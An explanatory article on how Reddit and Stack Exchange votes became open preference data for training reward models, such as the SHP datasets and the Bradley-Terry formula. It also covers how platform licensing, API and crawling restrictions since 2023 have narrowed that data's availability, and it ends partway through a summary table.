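# How platform licensing restrictions change whose preferences are in open alignment data

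## What is preference data, and how do forum votes supply it?

Preference data records which of two or more answers to the same prompt somebody judged better. Developers use it to train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to give answers that people like. It is one of the main tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. In the early 2020s, much of the preference data that anyone could download came from Reddit, a discussion site divided into topical forums called subreddits, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow for programmers. Users of both sites vote on one another's answers for their own reasons, and a dataset builder can treat the higher-scoring of two answers as the preferred one. Since 2023, both companies have restricted how outsiders may collect and reuse the posts.

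### From a comparison to a trained model

After its first stage of training, a language model only continues text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B receives an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model fills in George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and plant breeders' rights.

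Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, helps turn such a model into one that answers the way people want. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train the model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a second model, the reward model, which scores how good an answer is. Finally, they adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. RLHF is now one of several stages in finishing a model, and Lambert thinks it mainly affects style and preferences that are hard to measure. When a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can use a newer method that rewards correctness directly.

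People could in principle score the answers, but they would have to rate a new batch after every adjustment to the language model. *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, a guide from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, describes the usual alternative. Developers collect human judgments beforehand and train a reward model to imitate the raters. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation step adjusts the language model towards higher scores, all without further human rating. The original raters therefore influence every later score without seeing the answers being scored.

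The reward model learns from pairs by way of a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a study from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, use it in its standard form. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, to which the reward model assigns the scores $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, the probability that people prefer the first answer is

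$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the first answer receives a reward of 1.2 and the second 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + e^−0.8) is about 0.69, a 69% chance that people prefer the first answer. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.4 also give 69%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training penalises the reward model on each pair by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer people preferred. In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if people preferred the first answer, which the model rated more likely, and 1.17 if they preferred the second. Over many thousands of pairs, training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. Direct preference optimisation, a common alternative, uses the same pairs to train the language model itself to favour the preferred answers, without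 a separate reward model.

That single score has to reflect everything that made one answer better than another. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's text, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste, along with the annotator's psychology and culture and the interface used for the comparison. A pair records that B beat A but not why, so the source of the judgments matters much more than it would if each came with an explanation.

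### Where the judgments come from

Preference data comes from four groups. Forum users upvote and downvote one another's answers, and on Stack Exchange the person who asked can also mark one answer as accepted. Hired annotators compare answers under written guidelines, as they did for HelpSteer2, a set of about 7,000 comparisons with several annotators per item. Chatbot users pick the better of two replies while using a service. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, collects these choices with little control over how people make them. Model judges are language models that choose in place of a person. GPT-4 did this for most of the labels in RMB, a test set for reward models, and people then verified part of the set.

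Wang and colleagues turned to forums because hired annotation does not scale. Forum votes already exist in the millions and cost the dataset builder nothing. They also come from people who had a use for the answer, or at least an interest in the subject, which a paid annotator may not have. But nobody designed voting as a comparison, and a reader who upvotes one answer may not have read the others.

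### How SHP turns Reddit votes into pairs

In 2023 Kawin Ethayarajh of Stanford and three collaborators released the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). Each record contains a Reddit post that asks a question or gives an instruction, two direct replies to it, and a label showing which reply Reddit users preferred.

A Reddit comment's score starts at one point, and each upvote adds a point while each downvote subtracts one. Pairing two comments under the same post and labelling the higher-scoring one as better would favour earlier comments, because a late comment is seen only by readers who open the thread after it appears. ELI5, a dataset that Facebook's AI researchers drew from three subreddits in 2019, supplies comments and scores but does not use the times at which the comments were posted. The Stanford team consider scores alone insufficient for inferring a preference.

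SHP's builders therefore also use timestamps. Suppose someone starts a thread about an over-salted soup at 9:00. Comment A arrives at 9:10 and comment B at 12:10. When the builders collect the thread, A has 40 points and B has 65. B scored higher despite being visible for three hours less, so extra visibility cannot explain its lead, and the builders record that users preferred B to A.

If the scores were reversed, with A at 65 points and B at 40, A might be the better answer, or it might have gathered its extra 25 points before B existed. The final scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, so the builders leave the pair out.

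The documentation for Ethayarajh and colleagues' *SHP-2*, the enlarged successor to SHP, includes a record from the subreddit askculinary. A user wants to separate raspberries into their individual seeds, has been using tweezers, and has about ten pounds of fruit to finish by the end of the weekend. One comment suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose, and another explains that raspberry stains fade. The Pectinex comment was posted at 16:48:32 UTC on 13 November 2021, two seconds after the other, and had 340 points to the other's 166. It is labeled as preferred because it was posted later and has the higher score.

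The record also shows how coarse the rule is. Two seconds of extra visibility make almost no difference to a comment's score, yet if the Pectinex comment had been posted three seconds sooner, the same scores of 340 and 166 would have produced no record.

The Stanford team's dataset card for SHP gives two contradictory versions of this rule. The introduction states it as above, with the later comment preferred, but a numbered list of selection criteria further down reverses it, so that the preferred comment is the one that appeared no later than the other. The introduction is right, because the field seconds_difference, the number of seconds by which the preferred comment followed the other, can never be negative. The raspberry record also fits this version.

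Under this rule, a comment can beat only comments that are older or the same age, so the first comment under a post can lose pairs but almost never win one. The card does not mention this consequence. If a knowledgeable person answers first and outscores everybody who follows, that answer appears in no pair. The correction for visibility is sound, but it excludes many of the clearest preferences that users expressed. It might also teach a reward model to give lower scores to traits common in quick answers, such as brevity, though the card reports no test of this.

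SHP also includes only posts that consist of text rather than a link, date from before 2023, and are not marked as edited or as adult content. Posts needed a score of at least 10 and comments a score of at least 2, which means at least one upvote. The dataset excludes comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question, and it takes at most 50 comments from any post so that a few very large threads don't dominate. Because of the date cut-off, all of SHP predates the changes that Reddit and Stack Exchange have since made to their terms.

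The builders chose subreddits with at least 100,000 subscribers, posts that ask for something, a culture of valuing helpful replies, and answers based at least partly on fact. They included askscience but excluded AskAmericans, where people report their own experience. Reddit makes it hard to retrieve more than a subreddit's top thousand posts, so the builders started with those and used the site's search to find 25 similar posts for each. This gave them up to 7,500 posts per subreddit, weighted heavily toward threads that were already popular. The dataset contains 385,563 pairs from 18 subreddits, ranging from 3,041 pairs in asksocialscience to 62,888 in askengineers.

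To test how well a model can learn these preferences, the Stanford team trained SteamSHP-XL, a reward model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained it on SHP and the helpfulness comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic of people's choices between a chatbot's replies. SteamSHP-XL chose the preferred answer in 72.8% of test pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. A version about a quarter of the size reached 72.0%. Such a small gain from a much larger model suggests that much of the remaining error comes from the votes, which depend on things no one could predict from reading the two texts.

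### Larger collections and other rules

Stanford NLP's *SHP-2* applies the same idea to 4.8 million pairs in 129 subject areas, 70 of them subreddits and 59 Stack Exchange sites. Its download page has separate folders for the Reddit and Stack Exchange data, so a researcher can train on either alone.

One Stack Exchange record in *SHP-2* shows that a preference label may rest on only a few votes. A user of the site for academics asks how to reply to an author who wants to know whether the user anonymously reviewed the author's paper. The first answer mentions a referee who came forward after the review and received thanks by name in a later paper. The second, posted six hours and 24 minutes later, describes how Howard Percy Robertson refereed a paper by Einstein and Rosen and never told Einstein. *SHP-2* records a preference for the second answer because it has a score of 5 and the first has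 a score of 2. That three-vote margin may reflect how much voters enjoyed the Einstein anecdote.

Anthropic had used forum votes before SHP existed. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, trained reward models on 5.8 million pairs from Stack Exchange and 1.1 million from Reddit, as a first stage ahead of a much smaller set of comparisons by hired annotators. The company did not publish the Reddit pairs. For Stack Exchange they compressed the votes into a score:

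$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\big)$$

The score is logarithmic, so it rises by one point each time the votes roughly double: 7 upvotes give 3 points, 15 give 4 and 31 give 5. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both round to 7 points, so neither ranks above the other, which seems sensible because the gap could easily be chance. An answer accepted by the person who asked gets one extra point, about as much as doubling its votes would add. Any answer with a negative vote total scores −1.

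Hugging Face's preference dataset made Stack Exchange votes usable by anyone with a modest computer. The version called *StackExchange Paired* pairs answers to the same question, puts the better-rated one first, and includes at most ten pairs per question. In its guide, Hugging Face uses 100,000 of these pairs to train a reward model and another 50,000 to test it, then runs the full RLHF loop on Meta's LLaMA. Outsiders could follow every step from the votes to the finished chatbot.

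Wang and colleagues built the largest of the collections with known pair counts, about 15 million pairs from Stack Exchange. They subtract downvotes from upvotes and count an acceptance as one extra vote. This small difference from Anthropic's logarithmic rule can change which answer is labeled as preferred. For example, suppose an accepted answer has 7 upvotes, an unaccepted one has 10, and neither has downvotes. Anthropic's rule prefers the accepted answer, 4 to 3, while the rule of Wang and colleagues prefers the unaccepted one, 10 to 8.

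| Source | Pairs | What decides the winner | Allowance for earlier posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford (SHP) | 385,563 from Reddit | Higher score | The later comment must lead |
| *SHP-2* | 4.8 million from Reddit and Stack Exchange | Higher score | The later comment must lead |
| Askell and colleagues | 5.8 million from Stack Exchange, 1.1 million from Reddit | On Stack Exchange, rounded logarithm of upvotes, plus one for acceptance | None described |
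| Hugging Face | 10 to 100 million from Stack Exchange | Better rating, at most ten pairs per question | None described |
| Wang and colleagues | About 15 million from Stack Exchange | Net votes, with acceptance as one more vote | None described |

Only the Stanford sets correct for the head start of early answers. It is hard to tell whether this correction improves a reward model, because nobody in this group trained otherwise identical models with and without it. Uncorrected votes still seem useful for predicting human choices. Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums and tested it on human choices from Chatbot Arena. The model trained on Stack Exchange matched 62.8% of those choices, compared with 60.2% for the question site Quora and 55.1% for Reddit. On RMB, the figures were 76.7%, 66.1% and 59.5%.

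Reddit did worse in this comparison, and Wang and colleagues continued with Stack Exchange alone. However, the Stanford team thought timestamps were essential for Reddit data, and Wang and colleagues don't describe using them. Some of Reddit's deficit could therefore come from early comments that got more votes because more people saw them. Jokes or the choice of subreddits could also explain part of it. The comparison shows that Reddit votes were less useful than Stack Exchange votes under one particular recipe, which isn't enough to rank the two communities.

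Forum votes help most where careful human comparisons are scarce. Askell and colleagues found that a reward model pretrained on votes needed fewer of these expensive comparisons afterwards. Wang and colleagues measured the effect with larger models. They trained a 72-billion-parameter reward model on the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2, with and without first pretraining it on Stack Exchange votes. Pretraining raised accuracy on a set of coding comparisons from 60.8% to 69.3%. When they replaced HelpSteer2 with a set of about 800,000 comparisons, pretraining raised accuracy on the same test only from 72.2% to 73.5%. Losing access to the votes would therefore hurt a group that can afford only a few thousand human judgments much more than a company that can buy a million.

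### Do preferences carry over between subjects?

The evidence is mixed on whether what people consider a good answer differs by subject. If it does, losing a forum removes preferences that other forums cannot replace, but otherwise it hardly matters which forums a dataset covers.

The Stanford team's reward model, trained on all 18 subreddits, predicted votes with 65% to 80% accuracy, depending on the subreddit. But the team found that models transfer poorly between unrelated communities, and it warns users not to train on one and test on another, such as askculinary and askcarguys. This makes sense, since cooks and mechanics look for different things in an answer.

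Wang and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They trained one model on Stack Exchange's mathematics site alone and another on the whole network, then tested both on general conversation, coding, safety and other subjects. The mathematics model matched 62.9% of the Chatbot Arena choices, and the whole-network model matched 62.8%. On RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, they scored 83.3% and 84.4%. A model trained on Stack Overflow alone did about as well. Wang and colleagues infer that human preferences don't depend on the subject, at least among users of the same forum network.

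The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different tests. The Stanford team tested whether a model could predict the votes of a different community. Wang and colleagues mostly tested whether a model could recognise the better answer on a benchmark, where the worse answer is often wrong, off topic or incomplete. A model trained on mathematicians' votes can learn to spot a muddled reply without learning which answers car enthusiasts prefer. The mathematics model also had far more training data than the 45,710 pairs in askculinary, and it was built on a newer base model. General skill at judging answers seems to transfer between subjects, but the taste of a particular community may not, and that taste is what matters when studying whose preferences a dataset holds.

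The sources also differ on whether narrow vote margins are reliable. The Stanford team recommend pairs in which one comment has at least twice the score of the other, because these carry a stronger signal. Wang and colleagues sorted their pairs by margin and judged the groups about equal. There is some doubt about that judgment, because pairs with a margin of one or two votes gave 79.9% on RewardBench, while wider margins gave 84% to 86%. On another test, RM-Bench, however, the narrow margins did best.

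### What a vote does not measure

A comment with a high score may still be false. The Stanford team point out that most Reddit comments don't cite sources, although askhistorians is an exception because its moderators expect citations. A confident, plainly worded error can get more votes than a correct answer full of qualifications, and the reward model learns from those votes.

Votes do, however, carry some information about correctness. Wang and colleagues tested their models on pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, to questions in mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on Stack Exchange votes picked the right answer 62.1% of the time, and the one trained on Reddit votes did so 59.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A much larger model improved steadily when trained on more votes, while a very small one learned nothing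 useful for these tests. A rate of 62% is low for a developer who cares about accuracy, but higher than one would expect if voters rewarded only an appealing style.

SHP has a clearer gap in its coverage of harm. Its Stanford developers removed adult posts and chose well-moderated subreddits with rules against harassment and bigotry. Moderation makes these forums a good source of helpful answers, but the remaining data contains few toxic replies from which a reward model could learn to recognise toxicity. The developers advise against using SHP to reduce harm and refer readers to the harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF.

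Length gets mixed up with quality too. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to receive somewhat more votes, perhaps because their writers took more trouble. Wang and colleagues found that their reward models learned this pattern early in training. At that stage, the models relied on length more than the voters did. A model was right on 82% of the pairs in which users had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter. Further training narrowed the gap, but a small team with fewer pairs would stop before it closed.

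Forum pairs are also a different kind of text from what a reward model has to judge. People wrote both answers, and the exchange usually ends after one reply, whereas a chatbot writes in its own style and carries on a conversation. The web edition of Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that RLHF works better with comparisons between answers from the model in training, or a close relative, than with answers pooled from popular models. Forum answers are even less like the model's own output, which helps to explain why Askell and colleagues and Wang and colleagues trained on votes first and finished with other data.

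Voters can see how others have voted, a problem that no filter removes. Reddit displays the score beside the comment, and a high score makes further upvotes more likely. The Stanford team cites a 2013 study by Muchnik and colleagues for this effect, known as herding. The 340 points for the Pectinex comment are not the sum of 340 independent opinions, because a few early votes, cast for whatever reason, can start a lead that later readers extend.

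The timestamp rule does not prevent herding, because it corrects only for the head start of older comments and herding can favour a comment of any age. Suppose comment B in the soup thread appears three hours late but quickly draws five upvotes from people who are online at the time. Later readers see its score rising and upvote it too. B overtakes A, satisfies the rule and enters the dataset as the preferred answer, although readers who saw neither score might have split evenly. The Stanford team do not know whether herding changes what people prefer or only how they vote for a while. They caution that a model trained on SHP may be bad at predicting what people would choose if each voted without seeing the score, which is how annotators normally work.

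The voters also do not represent people in general, since Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries. Forum votes record how such a community collectively judged answers written by its own members, while the vote scores were publicly visible.

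## What have forums and Q&amp;A sites changed since 2023?

A site can stop outsiders from collecting its posts and votes, training models on them, republishing them, or analysing the people who wrote them. Building and releasing SHP involved collecting, training and republishing, and a researcher who wants to know whose preferences it records must also analyse the users.

Sites often allow some uses of their data and prohibit others. Stack Exchange, for example, still lets registered users download its posts and votes, but only if they agree not to train a language model on them. Some restrictions are contractual, set out in the terms of service or API conditions. Others are technical, such as requiring a login, limiting how many requests a program can make, or publishing a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that crawlers (programs that copy web pages automatically) should not visit.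 Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, but they can't get past a login page without an account.

### Reddit puts a price on its data

Until 2023, anyone could read Reddit through its Data API for free. On 18 April 2023, Reddit announced new terms. Developers could still show users' posts in an app, but they could no longer train an AI model on them without the rights holders' permission. In July, Reddit began charging for heavy use, at 24 cents per 1,000 requests (Fortune, 2023).

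The price drew far more protest than the training clause. Christian Selig, the developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that he would owe about $20 million a year. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, disputed this and put the infrastructure cost of supporting third-party apps at about $10 million a year. If Selig was roughly right, Apollo alone would have paid more than it cost Reddit to serve all the apps, which would mean Reddit was charging for the data as well as the servers. Thousands of subreddits went dark in protest that June, as Fortune's *Reddit is grappling with a user protest* (2023) describes.

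For a preference dataset, though, the price hardly matters. SHP drew on at most 135,000 threads, which at the new rate would cost $32.40 to collect with one request per thread, or $324 with ten. Reddit also kept a free allowance for small non-commercial programs. The main obstacle for dataset builders is the clause on training, which still applies if they pay the listed price.

In May 2023, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that had copied nearly all public Reddit posts and comments for years. Researchers could search or download them in bulk instead of each collecting the same threads. Reddit later restored access, but only for approved moderators.

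Old copies of the archive still circulate, and volunteers have extended them. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (April 2026) started from a file on Academic Torrents, a service for sharing large research datasets. It describes the file as covering the top 40,000 subreddits from June 2005 to December 2024, well past the date when Pushshift lost its access. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026) used Pushshift together with Arctic Shift, one of the volunteer successors, with approval from a university-style ethics board. A determined researcher can still get the posts, but from copies that Reddit doesn't sanction and that depend on a few volunteers.

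Reddit had said the API changes were aimed at large AI companies and promised to keep access free for researchers. In an August 2024 letter to the company, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote that the changes had nevertheless limited researchers' access and affected many tools, projects and archives (Lofgren, 2024).

By then Reddit had also restricted what paying customers could do with its data, including some analysis of its users. Its Public Content Policy of 9 May 2024 requires a contract for commercial use. Axios' *Reddit CEO* (2024) reports that Huffman compared these individually negotiated deals to company mergers. Customers may not use the data to build a competitor, to train AI that generates spam, or to construct identities for background checks. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* also lists facial recognition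 and government surveillance as forbidden uses, and notes that partners get no access to adult media.

Within weeks, in the middle of 2024, Reddit changed its robots.txt file, telling all crawlers without an agreement to stay away. It initially made an exception for the Internet Archive, the non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, but in August 2025 it limited the Archive's crawler to the Reddit homepage. Reddit said it did this because AI companies had been taking its posts from the Archive's copies.

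### Reddit for Researchers

Reddit has responded to complaints like Lofgren's with a programme called Reddit for Researchers. It runs the programme with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying private data. OpenMined's *Announcing our Partnership with Reddit to Expand Privacy-Preserving Researcher Access* describes a service for academics who use the data non-commercially.

The programme is small, with "dozens of researchers" taking part, according to OpenMined's undated progress report, *Reddit for Researchers Beta Program is Growing!* Their listed research topics are political discussion, health information, clinical trial recruitment, the detection of AI-generated text and the health of online communities. None of these involves training a reward model. OpenMined also planned an external review board, drawn from the research community, to approve data requests.

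Ari Stillman, who studies Reddit data, gave a much less favourable account at an internet research conference in October 2025. *Ethical Approaches to Working with Reddit Data* (Bruns, 2025) summarises the talk. Stillman said that the promised programme had failed to materialise and that researchers were instead sharing old archives and scraping the site (copying pages by program, usually without permission). OpenMined has an interest in reporting progress, and its participants' praise comes from people who got in. Both accounts can be true, since a trial with a few dozen places would seem like no programme at all to most people who used Pushshift.

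Even a much larger programme might not help with open preference data. OpenMined's software generally lets researchers run an analysis on data that stays with its owner and take away only the results. That suits a study of how often users of a subreddit disagree, but it doesn't produce a dataset like SHP, which another team can download, criticise and train on.

### From approval to closure

In November 2025 Reddit ended self-service access to its API. Under its Responsible Builder Policy, everyone needs approval before using the API for any purpose. Training an AI model requires written permission, even for non-commercial projects. Researchers may not keep copies of the data beyond the immediate project, and nobody may infer sensitive traits of users, such as their health or political views.

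This policy restricts all four uses. If the Stanford team started SHP under it, they would need Reddit's approval to collect the threads and its written permission to train SteamSHP-XL on them. They could not leave the pairs online for others to download, because copies would remain long after the project ended. A later researcher who suspected that the votes leaned towards one political side could not test this by inferring users' politics from their posts. The researcher could still survey volunteers, but that would be much slower and would reach different people.

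Researchers usually get around a ban on republishing posts by sharing only the posts' addresses and letting other teams download the text again, which is called rehydration. *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit* (2026), a study of 4 million posts about digital safety, does this because Reddit's terms preclude sharing the content and because users may later delete what they wrote. Other researchers have to fetch the posts themselves while respecting Reddit's controls.

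Rehydration, which means downloading posts again from a shared list of addresses, works poorly for preference data. Scores keep changing as people vote, so a pair that stood at 12 points to 10 when one team collected it may stand at 12 to 15 for the next, which flips the label. If an author deletes a comment, every pair containing it disappears. Two teams could therefore start from the same list a year apart and train on different preferences. The second team also needs a permitted way to download the comments, and Reddit is now removing those options.

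As late as August 2026, Reddit said it would continue to offer limited public access to its API, but on 30 September it published a timetable for closing it. Rijo (2026) describes the timetable in *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027*. Reddit accepts no new requests for access after 31 October, starts to cut off programs whose developers have not registered or responded to it on 12 January 2027, and closes public access for everyone else in March 2027. Developers must move to Devvit, Reddit's own platform for apps, or hold a written agreement. Rijo lists academic researchers among those affected.

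*Reddit RSS feeds shut down on 13 November over AI scraping* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 14,000 apps and bots had registered to move by the end of September. Many of them help moderators run their communities. Such tools can work inside Reddit's platform, unlike a dataset, which has to leave it.

Reddit's RSS feeds had a shorter deadline, 13 November 2026. RSS is an old format that lets a program check a page for new items without logging in. Reddit said scrapers were now using it on a large scale. Moderators can get alerts through an app for the chat service Discord, but Reddit told users "there is no replacement" for following other communities by RSS. The feeds were never a good source of votes, so their loss matters more to the volunteers and small tools that used them to detect new posts.

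Researchers were still using Reddit's official API to collect vote data in 2026. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (September 2026), a study of Reddit's AI search, collected posts, comments and scores through the API and kept to its rate limits. From March 2027, a team that wants to repeat the study will need an agreement with Reddit, the company it is auditing.

Reddit's website is the last open route, but on 29 October 2026 the company announced that the site would become a mainly logged-in service. *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (Fischer, 2026) reports that tests were to begin outside the United States before the end of the year. Visitors without an account will still see the homepage, and those who arrive from a search engine or a shared link will see the linked post. Reddit had not yet decided what else to leave open.

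Reddit's plan to make logins the norm affects most of its audience. In the second quarter of 2026, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily visitors (60%) were logged out, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm* (Rijo, 2026). Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, told Marketplace that people who read without taking part will lose access to the communities at the heart of the site (*Reddit pivots to a login-only experience*, 2026). The change doesn't directly alter who votes, because voting always required an account. But scrapers will need an account too, and anyone who opens one accepts Reddit's terms.

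### The Stack Exchange data dump

Stack Exchange started out more open than Reddit. Contributors publish under a Creative Commons licence that allows copying, and for years the company posted a quarterly data dump of the whole network on the Internet Archive. The dump included posts and votes, but not the identities of ordinary voters. Many contributors saw it as insurance, because somebody else could host the answers if the company failed or turned against its users.

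The dump expected in June 2023 did not appear. The company had switched off the process in late March because it was worried about AI companies taking the data without giving anything back. When the June dump failed to appear, many of the network's volunteer moderators were already on strike over the company's rules on AI-written answers. After protests, the company resumed the dump within weeks.

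Since July 2024, Stack Exchange has put new data dumps behind a login instead of posting them on the Internet Archive, with a separate file for each site. To download one, users must tick a box stating that they want the file for their own use and for projects that don't include training a large language model. The company says it may refuse future downloads to anyone who distributes a file for training such models.

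The condition probably bans training reward models on Stack Exchange votes, because reward models are normally adapted language models. People can still analyze or republish the posts for other purposes, such as linguistics research. But anyone who wants to repeat the work of Wang and colleagues with newer votes has to agree not to use the data that way.

Volunteers began collecting the separate files and uploading the complete set, and they were still doing so in 2026. People who download these copies never see the tick box, and whether its condition still applies to the copies is a legal question. Users also found that the June 2025 dump contained fabricated entries that matched nothing on the live site. These may have been planted to trace copying, as publishers of maps and directories have long done with false entries. Anyone who uses that dump now has to check it against the site, which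 users of earlier dumps didn't have to consider.

Stack Overflow began selling access to its content while restricting the free dump of the same material. It announced a partnership with Google in February 2024 and another with OpenAI in May. Some contributors reacted to the OpenAI deal by deleting their best answers or replacing them with protest messages. Moderators restored the text and suspended several accounts, on the ground that the answers belonged to the community's shared record. Under the licence, those contributors could not take their answers out of a product sold to AI companies, yet the public could no longer download the answers without conditions.

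### X and the shared signals

X, formerly Twitter, is a less important source of preference data, because a like on a post doesn't compare two answers to a question. However, its terms clearly separate collecting data from training on it. In June 2025 X added a line to its developer agreement that forbids customers from using its API or content to "fine-tune or train a foundation or frontier model". A company can pay X for millions of posts and analyse them, but it may not train such a model on them. xAI, which trains its Grok models on posts from X, had bought the site three months earlier.

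Other forums have adopted licensing signals that work across many sites. Really Simple Licensing, launched in September 2025 with the support of Reddit, Quora, Medium and Yahoo, lets a site add machine-readable licence terms to its robots.txt file. A site can allow free use, ask for attribution, or demand payment each time a crawler takes a page or a model uses it in an answer. Quora's support matters here because Wang and colleagues trained one of their reward models on its votes. The standard does not block crawlers by itself, so they can ignore its terms.

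Companies such as Cloudflare, which handles traffic between many websites and their visitors, can block AI crawlers for site owners. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new sites whether they want this, a change that Reddit and Stack Overflow both endorsed. For a small forum run by volunteers, this is probably the most consequential item on the list, because the owner can block crawlers with one click during setup, without drafting a policy.

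### How far the restrictions have spread

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) is the best-known measurement, but it is now dated because its data end in April 2024. It audited about 14,000 web domains that supplied text to three large training collections, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. The sample combined almost 4,000 of the domains that contributed the most text with 10,000 others chosen at random. The audit used saved copies of each site from 2016 onward to track changes in its robots.txt file and terms of service.

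"Consent in Crisis" found that restrictions on crawling rose steeply in the year after mid-2023. By April 2024, robots.txt rules fully restricted about 5% of the text in C4 and about 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. The gap suggests that many sites prohibited crawling in their terms but not in robots.txt, so a crawler that obeyed robots.txt would have broken those terms without detecting a conflict.

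Restrictive rules were also much more common on the largest sites, covering 26.5% of the top 2,000 domains but only 3.4% of the random sample. Lawenda (2026) cites these figures in *Who sets the consent signal?* as a reason to look beyond well-known sites. In that study, from November 2026, Lawenda examines who chose the restrictions on 3,445,751 reachable sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, crawled in October 2026. For each site, Lawenda checked whether the signal against AI training matched a template from a hosting company or shop platform, a file that other sites also used, or neither.

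Of the sites, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic, and most of that difference came from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops and adds a line against AI training to its customers' robots.txt files unless they change the setting. Archived copies suggest that it added the line across its shops in August or September 2026. Without this default, the Czech rate would fall to 0.84%.

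Sites were far more likely to carry the opt-out signal when their platform set it by default. Between 60% and 95% of shops on those platforms carried it, compared with at most 2.1% of sites whose owners had to switch it on. Lawenda calls a signal that a platform sets on behalf of its users "delegated consent".

Lawenda did not study forums, but the idea fits them even better than it fits shops. A Shoptet customer can change the default, but a person who answers questions on Reddit has no such setting and can neither withhold an answer from Google nor offer it to a university. When Reddit bars training, it decides for everyone who has ever posted there, including people who would happily have contributed their answers to an open dataset.

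Lawenda also found that measurements of this kind can undercount opt-outs. The study's lists of sites came from Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web are used in many training collections. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that block it tend to drop off its lists. To measure the effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. Of the reachable sites in that sample, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on Common Crawl's Slovak list, so the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. The true rate is probably higher still, because blocking inside Cloudflare's network doesn't show up in the files Lawenda collected.

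Longpre and colleagues weighted sites by how much text they supply to AI training, while Lawenda counted every site equally, so the difference between their results doesn't mean that opt-outs have become rarer since 2024. In Lawenda's data, too, popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as others. Popular sites matter most for preference data because collecting votes requires many users, so a dataset builder could have consent from 98% of websites and still have no large forums.

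### Payment, privacy and the contributors

Reddit's best argument against open copies of its data is that no one can make thousands of strangers stop using a deleted comment once they have downloaded it. Reddit's 2024 policy does require its customers to stop using comments that users delete, as Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports. SHP almost certainly still contains comments that users have since deleted from the site. Privacy is also a good reason to stop people from inferring a user's health or politics.

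Payment, unlike either argument, explains why a university needs written permission to train a small reward model when Google and OpenAI may use the same posts. Google's deal, which Reddit announced in early 2024, is reportedly worth $60 million a year, and OpenAI signed a similar one that May. Both include access to the Data API, which returns each comment's score along with its text, so the two companies can build pairs like those in SHP from recent votes. Jen Wong, Reddit's chief operating officer, described the site to Fischer as "a collection of human experiences and preferences" and said nothing else is comparable.

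Licensing is still a small part of Reddit's revenue. Revenue outside advertising, which includes the licences, was $48 million in the third quarter of 2026, about 5% of the total, compared with $847 million from advertising. According to Wong, logged-in users are about five times as engaged as logged-out ones, so the move to logins would make commercial sense even if nobody scraped the site. Huffman gave three motives for the move: a better experience for users, more advertising revenue and protection from bots. Heer (2026), in *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down*, finds two of the three believable and points out that Reddit will not compensate the people whose writing it protects.

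Some contributors also doubt the stated reason for ending RSS. Tsai (2026), in *Reddit to Remove RSS*, quotes the software developer Jeff Johnson, who noticed in June that Reddit had begun to limit how often programs could request the feeds. Johnson asks why Reddit would not tighten those limits if they were too loose. The objection has some force, although a scraper can get around a limit by spreading its requests over many addresses. Johnson planned to leave Reddit and close the support subreddit for one of his products.

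Among researchers, Stillman goes furthest in rejecting platform terms. In a talk summarised by Bruns, he argued that platforms write their terms to frustrate critical research in the public interest, and that this may justify ignoring the terms altogether while still meeting ethical duties to users. Few universities would endorse that position in writing. The recent Reddit studies are mostly more cautious and describe at length how the researchers respected rate limits, robots.txt or the privacy of the people they quote.

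Stack Exchange and X have each barred less than Reddit, which by March 2027 will have restricted every use in some form:

| Site | Date | Change | What it bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | April 2023 | New API terms | Training without permission from the rights holders |
| Reddit | May 2023 | Pushshift loses access | Collecting and republishing through the main research archive |
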